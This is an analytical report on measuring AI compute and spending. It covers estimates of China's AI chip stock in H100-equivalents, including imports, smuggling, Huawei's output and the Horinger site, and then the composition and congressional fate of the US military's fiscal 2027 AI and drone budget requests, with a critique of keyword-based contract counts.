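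H100e normally measures chips by their 8-bit performance, but the main chips in China have almost the same ratio to an H100 at 16 bits. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 752 teraflops in 16-bit format, or 0.76 of an H100. At 8 bits, the ratio is about 0.77.

Official bodies also disagree with one another. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS for the end of June 2026 (quoted in Internet Info Agency, 2026), 10 percent more than the ministry's figure. Combining that number with the ministry's September total gives growth of 8 percent for the quarter, while the ministry's own series shows 19 percent.

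Older reports are even harder to compare. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS for 2024, and the agency's report for 2025 gives 1,590 EFLOPS. The first figure covers all computing in 32-bit format and the second covers AI computing in 16-bit format, so the almost sixfold increase does not measure a year's growth. The same problem probably affects two figures that CAICT prints on one page. It gives a national total of 788 EFLOPS and says that the country's eight official computing hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS, of which 80.8 percent was for AI. The hub figure comes from the National Data Administration and is probably in 32-bit format. Comparing the two figures directly would give the hubs only 22 percent of national AI capacity, while the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) puts their share at more than 80 percent a year later.

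It is also unclear what officials count. CGTN reports a total of 1.88 million PFLOPS for March 2026, but a national monitoring platform had connected only 1.37 million PFLOPS of that. Shenzhen's published figure of 62 EFLOPS includes sites still under construction. Capacity figures also don't measure how much compute is used, and CAICT writes that workloads vary widely between data centers, especially among those built by local governments and state-owned companies.

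### Adding up the parts

The alternative is to count the chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up compute from four sources as of roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
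| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's AI compute, and the chips sold changed as US export rules tightened. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100s (62,000 H100e) before the United States restricted that chip in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but roughly the same computing speed, and sold about 121,000 and 116,000 of them before new rules restricted those too in October 2023. It sold almost 1.5 million of its next model for China, the H20, before the United States began to require a license in April 2025. AMD's chips add only about 22,000 H100e. For Nvidia alone, Epoch AI's median estimate is 400,000 H100e since 2022, while ChinaTalk's figures total 441,000 since 2020.

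An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's computing speed, so the 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e. But H20s have fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s for inference. Counting them in H100e therefore understates how many users they can serve.

Huawei's Ascend chips make up 77 percent of the Chinese-designed compute, with 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C. Alibaba's chip division comes next, with 470,000 much weaker chips that together provide 70,500 H100e. "Chinese-designed" is more accurate than "domestic" because a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The chips' actual performance is also uncertain. On paper, the 910C has 76 percent of the performance of an H100, but it reached only about 60 percent in tests by DeepSeek, according to Blablová and Rahman.

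The rented chips are in data centers outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia. As of early 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent them. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known project, then scaled up the total to account for unreported ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses in partnership with Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

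Ownership data already attribute these chips to cloud companies, so adding ChinaTalk's total to the American companies' holdings would count about a million H100e twice. For a comparison by location, China's figure is the sum of the first three rows, about 1.8 million H100e.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel long distances. That seems too pessimistic for the big clusters. During training, chips mostly exchange data within their own cluster, so a fast connection to China matters little. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

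The official total at the end of 2025, 1.59 million PFLOPS (1.61 million H100e), provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk counts 1.82 million H100e inside China with smuggled chips and 1.37 million without them. The official figure is about halfway between, so it supports the size of the estimate but doesn't show whether officials count smuggled chips. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after finishing, but the ranges are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck.

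### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000. It combines the results of two methods, one for each end of the trade.

The first method starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed cases from US indictments and press investigations that together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers (about 141,000 H100e) through a front company, although the indictment traces only $510 million of them to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its data centers. Epoch AI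 lists the missing 50,000 (111,000 H100e) as possibly diverted. Any that Chinese companies rent elsewhere in Southeast Asia should be counted as rented chips instead.

Epoch AI discounts these allegations, since many are unproven, and then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light:

smuggled compute = credible allegations ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that allegations covering 150,000 H100e are correct. A detection rate of 25 percent implies 600,000 H100e in total, a rate of 10 percent implies 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent implies 188,000. The published result of this method is similar, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gives the top of its detection range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote.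 In the example, a rate of 60 percent would raise the low end to 250,000 and leave the high end unchanged.

The second method estimates sales inside China, where trading in these chips is legal and sellers advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, and multiplies by 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. It allows a higher maximum for the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. It then scales up the result because some buyers import chips without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

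Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging random draws from their distributions, giving the first somewhat more weight. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one method is often paired with a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both rely on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same Supermicro servers. If the errors always went in the same direction, the combined range would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million, which is safer to use for decisions that depend on the extremes.

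Other estimates provide little independent confirmation. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch AI adapted CNAS's model for its resale estimate, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's result directly for 2024. A single case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro allegations became public.

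### Which part drives the uncertainty

Smuggling and foreign rental account for most of the uncertainty in the estimate of 2.8 million H100e. The ranges span 1.15 million H100e for smuggled chips and 1.2 million for rented chips, compared with 540,000 for Chinese-designed chips and 175,000 for legal imports. Smuggling could raise the central estimate the most, by almost 900,000 H100e, while rental could lower it the most, by 426,000. An estimate of compute inside China excludes foreign rental, so smuggling is its main source of uncertainty.

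The ends of ChinaTalk's overall range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are the sums of the four estimates' low ends and high ends. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, an analyst can square the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The range would be narrower still if errors in the smuggling and rental estimates tended to offset each other, for example because stricter enforcement reduces smuggling but pushes Chinese companies to rent more.

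### Huawei's Horinger site

Satellite images can provide a check on a small part of the domestic total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing three zones in October 2023, but only the western and southern zones got enough cooling for AI chips, so Epoch AI leaves out the northern one.

The images also help show when a building is running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored smears, while a still one looks sharp. In cool weather, working cooling towers may also give off visible water vapor.

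| Date | Evidence | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, with moving fans | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; none above Building 4, which still has a crane over it | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, with moving fans and parked cars | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, with moving fans | 81,000 | 170 MW |

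Moving fans show that a building is giving off heat, but not that every rack inside is full. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the area's data centers, and assumes that the chips are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. It extrapolates Building 2's start date from the building's completion filing, which came around September 23. Allowing three months for installing servers, Epoch AI expects the building to start operating around December 22 and bring the site to 104,000 H100e.

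In Epoch AI's November data, Horinger had 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site, but 18 percent of its IT power. Its compute per megawatt is

81,000 H100e ÷ 170 MW = 476 H100e per MW

Stargate Abilene has 864 H100e per megawatt. An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and applied Abilene's ratio would estimate 147,000 H100e, about 80 percent too many. Most of the difference comes from the chips' efficiency. Based on the figures in Blablová and Rahman, the 910C does about 1.1 teraflops per watt at 16 bits, while the B200s at Abilene do about 1.9 at their 1,200-watt rating.

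The ratio could get worse. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to open in early 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips and to add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or only 274 H100e per megawatt. The 950 does fewer 8-bit operations per second than the 910C and has smaller processors, probably because Huawei wanted fewer of them to have defects. It can calculate with 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed, but that isn't counted in H100e.

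Horinger's listed cost of $6.4 billion matches 170 MW multiplied by Epoch AI's standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not evidence of what Huawei paid.

### The dispute over Huawei's prospects

Forecasts of China's domestic supply depend mainly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number. Epoch AI's forecast starts from the supply of memory. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and US export controls have restricted sales of it to China since December 2024.

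| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from Chinese factories |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and a 910C as 0.77, so the mix comes to roughly 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in the same year, about 25 times as much. Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM, and the stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

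By 2028, Nvidia's lead over Huawei would depend less on memory supply and more on how much computing its chips do per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times (73 × 2.7) as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11 times while the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, which still leaves Nvidia about 100 times ahead. More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up, because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors, cannot match TSMC's manufacturing.

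People who expect more from Huawei point to its large linked systems. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips with its fastest network. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and plans to ship one with 8,192 in the last quarter of 2026. Many recent models consist of separate parts called experts, and spreading these over thousands of chips reduces each chip's work. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in this area. But in the largest system, data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system down.

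Linking chips can make them more useful, but it doesn't increase the supply. If the new system uses the 950DT, the 320,000 expected in 2026 would fill only 39 such systems. Software also limits what developers can do with the chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

The other argument for Huawei is rapid growth. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited a reported production target of 400,000 Ascends for that year, half of what Epoch AI now estimates. They also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that China was "right behind us". Huang was then lobbying for permission to sell chips to China, so he had an interest in making Chinese competitors look strong. According to market data in CAICT's report, Chinese makers' share of AI chip shipments in China doubled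 from 15 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. The ministry's figures imply that China added 1,538 EFLOPS, or almost 1.6 million H100e, in the year to September 2026. That is far more than Huawei's expected output for all of 2026, so other chipmakers, imports and older chips must account for much of the increase, unless officials began counting data centers they had missed before.

Past growth is a weak guide to future growth because Huawei achieved much of it with foreign processors and memory that it can no longer buy openly. The government's plans are modest by comparison. According to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the ministry has set a target that would equal 9.9 million H100e in 16-bit format. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 37 percent a year, a quarter of the latest rate. The target is also less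 than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

Epoch AI's forecast is much less certain after 2028. It calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if Chinese factories expanded production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) very quickly. Analysts can check whether this is happening by tracking China's HBM output, which would have to rise many times over before Huawei's chip output could.

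### What H200 exports would change

A change in export rules could affect the count faster than a new factory would. In December 2025, the think tank IFP (2025) noted a press report that the US Commerce Department would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had received licenses but had not begun shipping by the end of January 2026. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so 880,000 H200s would match the total computing speed of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

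A license does not guarantee sales. The United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip and sales did not resume. Official Chinese totals do not separate imported chips from domestic ones, so analysts cannot use them to tell whether H200s have arrived. Analysts should add H200s to the legal total only when Nvidia reports revenue from them. They should then reconsider their smuggling estimates for the same months, because buyers who can get an H200 legally have less reason to pay a smuggler.

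## Reading US military AI budgets and contracts

A journalist could take three different figures for US military AI spending in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 through September 2027) from the Department of Defense's budget request: $58.5 billion, $54.6 billion or $46 billion. Most of the money depended on a bill that Congress had not passed by early December 2026.

### Three totals for one year

| Figure | What it covers | Part requested as mandatory funding |
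|---|---|---|
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | At least $46.0 billion |
| $54.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and buys drones | $53.6 billion |
| $46.0 billion | Sovereign AI Infrastructure | All of it |

The $58.5 billion figure comes from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The total includes $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion for building AI into weapons and office work, and $2.2 billion for research. Another $2.3 billion is for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders combine data from all the services and choose targets. The book does not itemize the remaining $1.2 billion.

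The $46.0 billion is part of the $58.5 billion, so adding the two would count it twice. The $54.6 billion for drones appears to be separate, because the book lists it under a different heading. Adding it to the $58.5 billion gives $113.1 billion, but much of the drone money would pay for things few people would call AI.

The department uses the figure $20.6 billion for two different amounts of drone spending. In the overview book, it is the total for defenses against drones, including $14.4 billion from the new drone program, Drone Dominance. In the slides of the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), it is the money for other autonomous systems on top of Drone Dominance's $53.6 billion, which makes a total of $74.2 billion. The book's figures add up to $74.6 billion, with $54.0 billion for autonomous systems and $20.6 billion for defenses against them. Adding the book's $20.6 billion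 to Drone Dominance's $53.6 billion would give nearly the right total, but it would count the $14.4 billion twice and leave out most of the older drone programs.

### What the drone program would buy

Drone Dominance accounts for all but $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it into five parts.

| Part | Request | Share | What it would pay for |
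|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.85 billion | 31% | Drones for air, land, surface and underwater use |
| Defense against drones | $14.40 billion | 27% | Protection for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | 25% | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms, transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50 billion | 8% | Software and interfaces that let drones work together |
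| Force generation | $4.32 billion | 8% | Personnel, exercises and maintenance |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is mainly for the software that makes drones autonomous. Many of the drones and interceptors will also contain AI, but the department does not say how much of their price is for AI. An analyst can therefore treat $4.5 billion as a rough minimum for AI spending in this program, and the true figure is certainly below $53.6 billion.

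The whole program is a single line in the research and development tables, although its largest part is for buying drones. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the military can buy items with research money, but typically not in large lots, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The group's $54.6 billion is 16 percent of the $343.7 billion the department requested for research and development. Anyone using that total to measure military research would count drones, containers and leased sites as research.

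### Comparing the request with fiscal 2026

Breaking Defense calculates that the group's budget would rise by 24,070 percent, from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. That is correct for the group, but other parts of the military were already buying drones in 2026. The department also describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with a single year's budget exaggerates the growth.

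A better starting point is the $13.4 billion that the department requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, about $9.4 billion of it for aircraft. The closest figure for 2027 is the $54.0 billion in the overview book for autonomous and remotely operated systems, four times as much, but $39.2 billion of that is for Drone Dominance. Without it, the request is $14.8 billion, 10 percent more than the year before. That percentage is approximate because the department may have defined the category slightly differently in the two years.

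The $13.4 billion is not comparable with the $58.5 billion for AI, because the first figure is mostly for drones, while the second is mostly for data centers and excludes the drone program.

### Why the procurement table shows only $4.2 billion

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reported that the department wanted $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The article was based on the procurement table, which lists that amount under that name. The other $41.8 billion is in budget lines without "AI" in their names. An attachment to the mandatory budget overview shows which budget line funds each program.

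| Program | Request | Name of the budget line | Type of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $29.5 billion | Major Equipment, OSD | Procurement |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $12.3 billion | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $4.2 billion | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | Procurement |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | Research |
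| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Alpha-1 Development Activities | Research |

OSD is the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the Defense Information Systems Agency runs the department's networks. The five lines add up to $48.9 billion, but searching the line names for "artificial intelligence" would find only the $4.2 billion, or 9 percent. The $29.5 billion is especially easy to miss because it shares a general equipment line with a $1 billion investment fund. Analysts who have only the procurement table should look for general lines that suddenly grow by billions of dollars.

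The overview book calls the whole $46.0 billion the "AI Arsenal", while the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), a report for members of Congress, uses "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" for the $29.5 billion alone. The report does not cover operation and maintenance, which explains the missing $12.3 billion but not the other $4.2 billion.

The department wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with a shared system of large government-owned data centers, regional centers near military commands at home and abroad, and small computing units in containers for use in the field. The system would also serve the intelligence agencies, so not all of the $46 billion is military spending in the narrow sense. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes for commercial sites, the full sum would pay for about 1.2 GW of IT power, but the plan also includes services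 and sites that may cost more.

Some of the $46 billion would go to capacity that contractors own and operate, so adding the full amount to the hyperscalers' capex could count some equipment twice.

### The request in Congress

Congress handles this money through separate bills. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and approves programs but provides no money. Discretionary funding comes from the defense appropriations act. The department was counting on mandatory funding from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

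Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, told reporters in April that mandatory money gave it more freedom to choose when to commit the funds. He said the department had used the money for one-time increases and for fields where technology changes quickly, such as drones. Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble because the Republicans could lose control of one chamber of Congress in the November elections.

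The gamble seems to have failed. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that by June Senate appropriators doubted another defense reconciliation bill would pass. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation*, 2026). He thought a smaller bill might still be possible, to fill the gap that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Such a bill would probably put munitions and operating costs ahead of AI data centers.

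Senate appropriators moved some of the requested mandatory money into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the November bill, puts the amount at nearly $69 billion. The bill adds $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If this is on top of the $1 billion in discretionary funding that the department requested, the group would get $4 billion. A newspaper could accurately describe that total as a 93 percent cut from the request or as an almost 18-fold increase in the group's budget from 2026. The committee also spread its drone money across the services, so the group's own budget line may not include all of it.

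This bill would fund a much smaller share of the mandatory request for drones than for missile defense. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the committee's treatment of the planned missile shield as a deep cut, but the shield would still get $9.4 billion of the $17.5 billion requested as mandatory funding, or 54 percent. The autonomous warfare group would get an extra $3 billion, which is less than 6 percent of its mandatory request.

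The committee's figures also limit how much it could have moved for AI infrastructure. New multiyear munitions contracts ($40.6 billion), the missile shield ($9.4 billion), F-35 fighters ($5.7 billion) and the autonomous warfare group ($3 billion) total $58.7 billion. If all of that was in the mandatory request, about $10 billion of the $69 billion was left for everything else. Putting all of the remainder into AI infrastructure would have covered less than a quarter of the $46 billion.

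The House-passed NDAA, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version and the House Appropriations Committee's bill have no discretionary money for the AI Arsenal. The department requested zero discretionary dollars for the program, so although all three bills match the request, according to the Congressional Research Service, the match isn't evidence of full support.

The AI provisions in these bills are mostly rules. The House appropriations bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The Senate committee's version of the NDAA would withhold some of the autonomous warfare group's money until the department submits overdue reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot program on data security for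 AI systems and a study of the department's semiconductor needs.

That text dates from December 8, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) also released a negotiated version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. Even an agreement would not provide any money, so in December 2026 an analyst should record the $46 billion as a request, not an appropriation.

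Without a reconciliation bill, between $9.6 billion and $12.5 billion of the $58.5 billion remains. The higher figure excludes only the $46.0 billion for infrastructure. The lower figure also excludes AI-Enabled Deterrence and the Pace Setting Projects, which the department requested as mandatory funding and may have included in the $58.5 billion. For autonomous systems, dropping Drone Dominance and adding the Senate committee's $3 billion gives about $17.8 billion, a third more than the 2026 request.

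Mandatory money can also be slow to reach contractors. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the department had obligated only 50 percent of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. At that rate, about $23 billion of a $46 billion program would be under contract after a year. The committee was arguing for yearly appropriations, which it controls, but its figure still shows why an appropriation shouldn't be treated as the year's spending.

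Reconciliation money is also harder to follow. For the 2025 law, Congress did not publish the usual statement that ties each provision to a budget line. If a similar law funded AI infrastructure, analysts would have to rely on the department's later account of where the money went.

### Spending that the AI totals miss

Some AI spending is secret. The department gives a total of $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence and says only that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Parts of Drone Dominance are classified too. Both public totals are useful, but outsiders cannot tell how much would go to software, computing or weapons. Entirely secret programs may not appear in any public AI total.

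Other AI spending is part of larger programs. The department's slides list the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone designed to fly with crewed fighters, among its autonomous systems. Its budget covers the airframes, the engines and the software that flies it, and the public totals don't separate them. Counting the whole aircraft as AI would overstate the spending, but leaving it out would miss one of the military's more ambitious uses of AI. An analyst should publish totals with and without the aircraft, or at least say whether a total includes it.

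Software is easy to overlook for a different reason. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that commands buy most of their AI software with operation and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs. Research and procurement tables do not include these purchases. They are also easy to cut when a war drives up operating costs, as the war with Iran did in 2026. The White House asked Congress in June for $67.1 billion in emergency defense money, but Lackey found no line for AI software in the request. The closest was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from a line for AI software. However, the $12.3 billion for AI infrastructure is also in an operation and maintenance account, which supports the point that these accounts are a place to look for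 AI spending.

The same software can also appear in two totals. PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027 to Move Beyond ‘Fragmented’* describes a request for more than $2 billion in command-and-control licenses and support, including over $1.5 billion for Palantir's Maven Smart System. The overview book's $2.3 billion also includes Maven, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

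The Defense Department has had trouble listing its own AI projects. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department's first inventory contained 685 projects as of April 2021. The inventory covered only unclassified projects with research or procurement funding, so it left out classified projects and any software that commands had bought with operation and maintenance money. GAO recommended that the department develop a plan with milestones for completing the inventory. Even a complete inventory would not show total spending unless it included each project's cost.

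The department failed its ninth financial audit in November 2026 and hopes to pass one in 2028. Until it does, outsiders cannot check estimates of AI spending against an audited department-wide total.

### Counting contracts by keyword

Analysts can use contracts to estimate AI spending without relying on the department's budget categories. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) took this approach in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, the third Brookings study of this kind. They searched a database from the company Leadership Connect for new federal contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI", then added up the contracts' obligations and potential value.

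| Study | Period covered | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The report calls the last row the "2026 budget", but most of these contracts date from 2023 to 2025. Saying that the government spent $91.8 billion on AI in 2026 would therefore get both the amount and the year wrong.

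Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by over 150 percent between the first two studies and by 966 percent between the last two. The studies cover unequal periods of about 63, 20 and 30 months, so these percentages are not directly comparable. Dividing each total by its number of months gives about $4 million, $34 million and $240 million a month, which is a rise of roughly eightfold and then sevenfold.

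The periods are also unevenly spaced, with about three and a half years between the midpoints of the first two and only about two years between those of the last two. Spending therefore grew about 1.8-fold a year between the first two periods and 2.6-fold a year between the last two. Growth did accelerate, but 2.6-fold a year is a much safer basis for a forecast than a rise of 966 percent. The estimate is still rough because agencies had less time to place orders under the newest contracts.

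Potential value rose even more sharply, 20-fold between the last two studies, mostly because agencies signed contracts with high ceilings and left the orders for later. A single new contract with a $10 billion ceiling would add more than twice the total potential value in the 2024 study, even if the military ordered almost nothing under it. Ceilings can also be counted more than once. If five companies compete for orders under a shared $1 billion ceiling and a database lists the full amount for each, the total is $5 billion instead of $1 billion.

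Denford and colleagues often describe potential value as spending. For example, they write that the Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of "the federal AI spend", but this is its share of potential value ($90.7 billion of $91.8 billion). Its share of obligations could be quite different.

Several of the published numbers do not fit together:

- The report gives the Department of Defense 657 contracts in 2024, but the whole sample for that study has 489. The 657 may be a running total that includes the department's 254 contracts from the first study. That would leave 403 new ones, and the increase to 1,319 in 2026 would be more than threefold instead of twofold.
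- The report describes the rise in the department's potential value from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion as 1,605 percent. The correct figure is about 2,000 percent.
- Two industry categories supposedly make up 98 percent of federal AI spending. The amounts given for new contracts in these categories are $366 million and $17 million, which together come to only 5 percent of the $7.2 billion. These amounts may come from the 2024 study. The report also says that many contracts have no industry code yet.

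The main finding that AI contracts have grown quickly holds despite these errors, but an analyst should check the underlying contract data before using any of the detailed breakdowns.

The keyword search misses secret contracts and those that mention only "machine learning", "computer vision" or a product name such as Maven. It also counts the full value of contracts in which AI is only a minor feature. Some matches may not involve AI at all. In health programs, "AI" often stands for "American Indian", and the Department of Health and Human Services has the second-highest number of contracts in the study. The published method does not mention checking for such cases.

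As in databases of private funding, some of the measured growth could also come from suppliers adding "AI" to the descriptions of products they have sold for years.

An analyst can correct for the keyword's errors by checking two samples. Reading a random sample of the contracts found shows how much of their value really is for AI. Searching for AI contracts already known from other sources shows how much the keyword finds. The corrected total is

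AI obligations = obligations found × share that is really AI ÷ share of known AI contracts found, by value

If a keyword search finds $3 billion in contracts, 80 percent of that money is for AI, and the search finds half of the known AI contracts, the estimated total is $3 billion × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = $4.8 billion. The list of known contracts will contain too many famous ones, which are more likely to have "AI" in their descriptions. The search therefore probably finds less than half of all AI contracts, and the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

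The budget provides another rough check. The $7.2 billion in contracts averages about $2.9 billion a year across all federal agencies, while the Department of Defense alone requested $12.5 billion for AI and command systems in fiscal 2027, excluding infrastructure. Part of the gap exists because the contracts are older and spending has grown since. The budget also pays for the department's own laboratories and staff, and for AI inside larger contracts. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the keyword misses a lot of AI spending.

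### Where a $9.3 billion market total comes from

The market research company Grand View Research estimated the world market for military AI at $9.31 billion in 2024 and projected growth of 13 percent a year until 2030. News articles and company presentations often cite the 2024 figure. The company sells the full report, and its public summary gives totals and broad categories. The summary does not list the contracts or programs behind them, so a reader cannot tell how the estimate treats a drone with AI software, a rented data center or a secret program.

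At 13 percent annual growth, the company's estimate of the world market would reach about $13.4 billion in 2027. The US military requested $12.5 billion for AI and command systems for that year, which would be 93 percent of the market and leave less than $1 billion for China, Russia, Europe and everyone else. Either the company defines military AI much more narrowly than the Department of Defense does, or its total is too low.

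## Estimating military AI spending in other countries

China publishes a total for national defense every year, but no figure for military AI. Outside estimates therefore start with procurement notices, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, announces what it wants to buy and who won the contract. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published three studies of these notices, in 2021, 2025 and 2026. Only the 2021 study gave a yearly total, of at least $1.6 billion.

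### How CSET finds AI contracts

One purchase can produce several notices. The PLA may first publish a request for proposals and later an award notice, which names the supplier and often gives the price. Only awards are evidence of a purchase, and an analyst who adds requests to awards will count many projects twice.

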